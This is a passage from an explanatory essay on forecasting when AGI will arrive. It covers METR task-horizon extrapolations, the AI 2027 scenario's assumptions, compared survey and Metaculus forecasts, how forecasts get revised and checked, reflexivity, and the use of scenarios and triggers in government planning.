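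*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites tentative extrapolations in which AI carries out months-long projects in AI research by mid-2028. By the same arithmetic, AI would first complete a three-month project between mid-2027 and early 2029. Such a system could affect AI research enormously, but it would still not meet most definitions of AGI, which require more than software and research.

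The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, relied partly on METR's trend for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems take over programming and then research at a leading AI company during 2027, and quickly become far more capable than people. One version of the model behind it assumed that each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then finite:

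207 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 207 ÷ 0.1 = 2,070 days

Under this assumption, the horizon becomes infinite in less than six years, whether it starts at one minute or 16 hours. Critics objected that the assumption determines the date more than any data does. The forecasters made it because people can work on projects of almost any length, so an AI that matched them would have no limit on its horizon. They also thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks might require fewer new skills than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks. Both reasons are plausible, but neither justifies choosing 10% rather than 3% or 20%.

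### Forecasts side by side

| Forecast | What has to happen | 50% date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Science continues without disruption |
| AI Futures Project's survey, 2025 | AI is better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | AI passes a set of tests, one of which involves assembling a model car | October 2032 | None |
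| FRI's experts, spring 2026 | AI beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| FRI's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 | The same |

The second row comes from the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which describes an open survey whose participants were probably unusually interested in AI. Metaculus has to choose verifiable tests. Sarma and colleagues think this makes its target easier to reach than AGI in the usual sense, and its forecast dates therefore earlier.

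The dates in the last two rows, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, make AGI look more certain than the panelists thought it was. They are median dates that assume AGI arrives before 2100, and the median panelist gave that only an 80% chance. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and the chance reaches 50% at a later date.

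FRI's panelists also forecast AGI indirectly, by predicting whether most of the panel will agree that it exists. An earlier question of this kind caused confusion. A note on *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's announcement of the panel, explains that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. FRI first reported this as a 23% probability of the scenario, and corrected the wording after a critic objected. Someone who was certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose that scenario would also have answered 23%, but would have given it no chance of winning a majority.

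Several forecasts moved later and then earlier again during 2025 and 2026. The median forecast on Metaculus was about 2070 in 2020 and 2031 at the end of 2024. It slipped to about 2033 by early 2026, then moved back to 2032 by July. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model in which AI takes over all programming about three years later than in its April 2025 model. It moved its dates earlier again in April 2026, when it put the doubling time of METR's horizon at 4 to 4.5 months.

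A forecaster can revise her estimate often and still be responding correctly to evidence. Suppose she gives AGI by 2035 a 50% chance. If she responds correctly, the squares of all her changes until the answer is known should add up to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average. A change of ten percentage points contributes 0.01, so she should expect about 25 changes of that size, or nearly three a year. She would be reacting to noise if she changed her forecast by ten points every week, and ignoring evidence if she never changed it.

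The reasons for a revision are more informative than how often it happens. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast three years later mostly because it changed its view of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the programming, though little had happened in the world to require the change. A date that can move three years when forecasters rebuild their model is uncertain by at least that much. Each year without AGI also rules out the earliest dates, so forecasts should move later if opinions stay the same, yet the forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys have moved earlier every time. Different people answered each survey, but AI researchers as a group seem to have underestimated the progress that followed.

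### Results for 2025

Some short-range forecasts by the same people can now be checked. The AI Futures Project reports that participants in its 2025 survey were about right on benchmark scores, unlike the 2022 tournament participants, whose forecasts were too low. The survey participants underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated public attention to AI.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasters who expected AI to surpass people by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a median forecast for AGI of about 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree largely about whether AI that scores highly on benchmarks will go on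 to automate research and other work, so accurate forecasts of benchmark scores can't show which of them is right.

The AI Futures Project also graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025. It found that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, AI becomes better than the best programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would take 35 months, until March 2028.

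That is a respectable result for such a specific scenario, though the forecasters graded their own predictions and could have been generous about what counted as "on schedule". It supports the scenario's predictions for the first year. The dramatic claims concern what happens after AI takes over most AI research, and a forecaster who rejected all of them could have made much the same predictions for 2025.

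### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts of AGI, unlike forecasts of eclipses, can affect when the event happens, because companies and governments may act on them. Social scientists call this *reflexivity*.

A forecast can help bring about what it predicts. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, an engineer at a chip company, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was following a smooth curve. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that the curve predicted progress so well that the American semiconductor industry made it part of its official plans. Companies then worked to keep up with the forecast, so its later accuracy was partly their own doing.

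Something similar may be happening with AGI. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to invest over $300 billion in 2025, largely in computing for AI. Some people treat this as independent evidence that AGI is near, since the companies are risking their own money. Sarma and colleagues reply that the biggest investors often predict the earliest dates, so the forecasts and the investment reinforce each other. A company may also invest because it fears a rival will build AGI first, even if it thinks AGI is unlikely to arrive soon.

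A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. If predictions of an early arrival alarm voters, governments may restrict AI development or companies may slow down. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 34% of researchers said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and another 34% said the same of faster progress. Portfolio reports that support for much slower progress rose from 5% to 9%.

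Suppose that publishing a probability *q* of AGI by 2035 leads to restrictions, so that the real probability becomes 0.6 − 0.4*q*. A forecaster who says 60%, which would be right if nobody listened, reduces the probability to 36%. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is the solution of

*q* = 0.6 − 0.4*q*

which is about 43%. If forecasts attract investment instead, the real probability might be 0.1 + 0.8*q*. A forecaster who says 30% then produces a probability of 34%, and one who says 70% produces 66%. Over many such events, both would look almost perfectly calibrated, although they disagree by 40 points.

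Reflexivity therefore makes it harder to learn from results. If a forecaster warns of AGI by 2030 and governments respond by delaying it, she will get a bad score for a useful warning. She can partly avoid this with conditional forecasts, such as one probability if governments add no restrictions and another if they limit the size of training runs. However, at most one of the two can be scored.

### Probabilities or planning scenarios

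Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts mainly as scenarios for planning. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would have serious consequences. A government that is given a probability of 20% also doesn't learn which of its options would change that figure. Sarma and colleagues suggest preparing for several futures. In one, larger versions of today's systems become AGI by the early 2030s. In another, AGI needs new methods and takes decades. In a third, AGI comes soon but businesses are slow to use it.

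They combine this with *triggers*, observable events that prompt a government to reconsider its plans, such as an AI system completing software projects of several weeks by itself or the automation of more than half of AI research. Different policies can also depend on different evidence. Safety measures should respond to what AI systems can do, while help for displaced workers can wait for changes in the labour market.

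This advice suits a subject on which forecasts differ by decades, but governments that receive no probabilities will have to supply their own, as with climate scenarios. Even a range of probabilities is enough to rule out some choices. If every serious forecast gives at least a 10% chance of AGI within 15 years, a government has no good reason to plan a 30-year project as though AGI were impossible.

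Triggers also work only if they leave enough time to act. Suppose a safeguard takes three years to build, and a government will start once AI can complete a one-month project, or 167 hours of work. Getting from there to a 2,000-hour horizon takes 3.6 doublings, which is about 320 days at the faster rate and 740 at the slower one. Both are shorter than three years, so the government would have to start before the trigger, based on a forecast. It could wait for the trigger if the safeguard took only six months to build.

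Sarma and colleagues set the trigger for AI research at 50% of research "substantially automated", which may already have happened, depending on what that phrase means. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that AI at least collaborates in more than 90% of the company's work on AI research and development. But according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI systems completed only 26% of that work by themselves, with high-level human supervision, in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Only the 90% figure passes the threshold. A government that wants to act on such a trigger has to specify in advance which figure it will use and have someone other than the company measure it.
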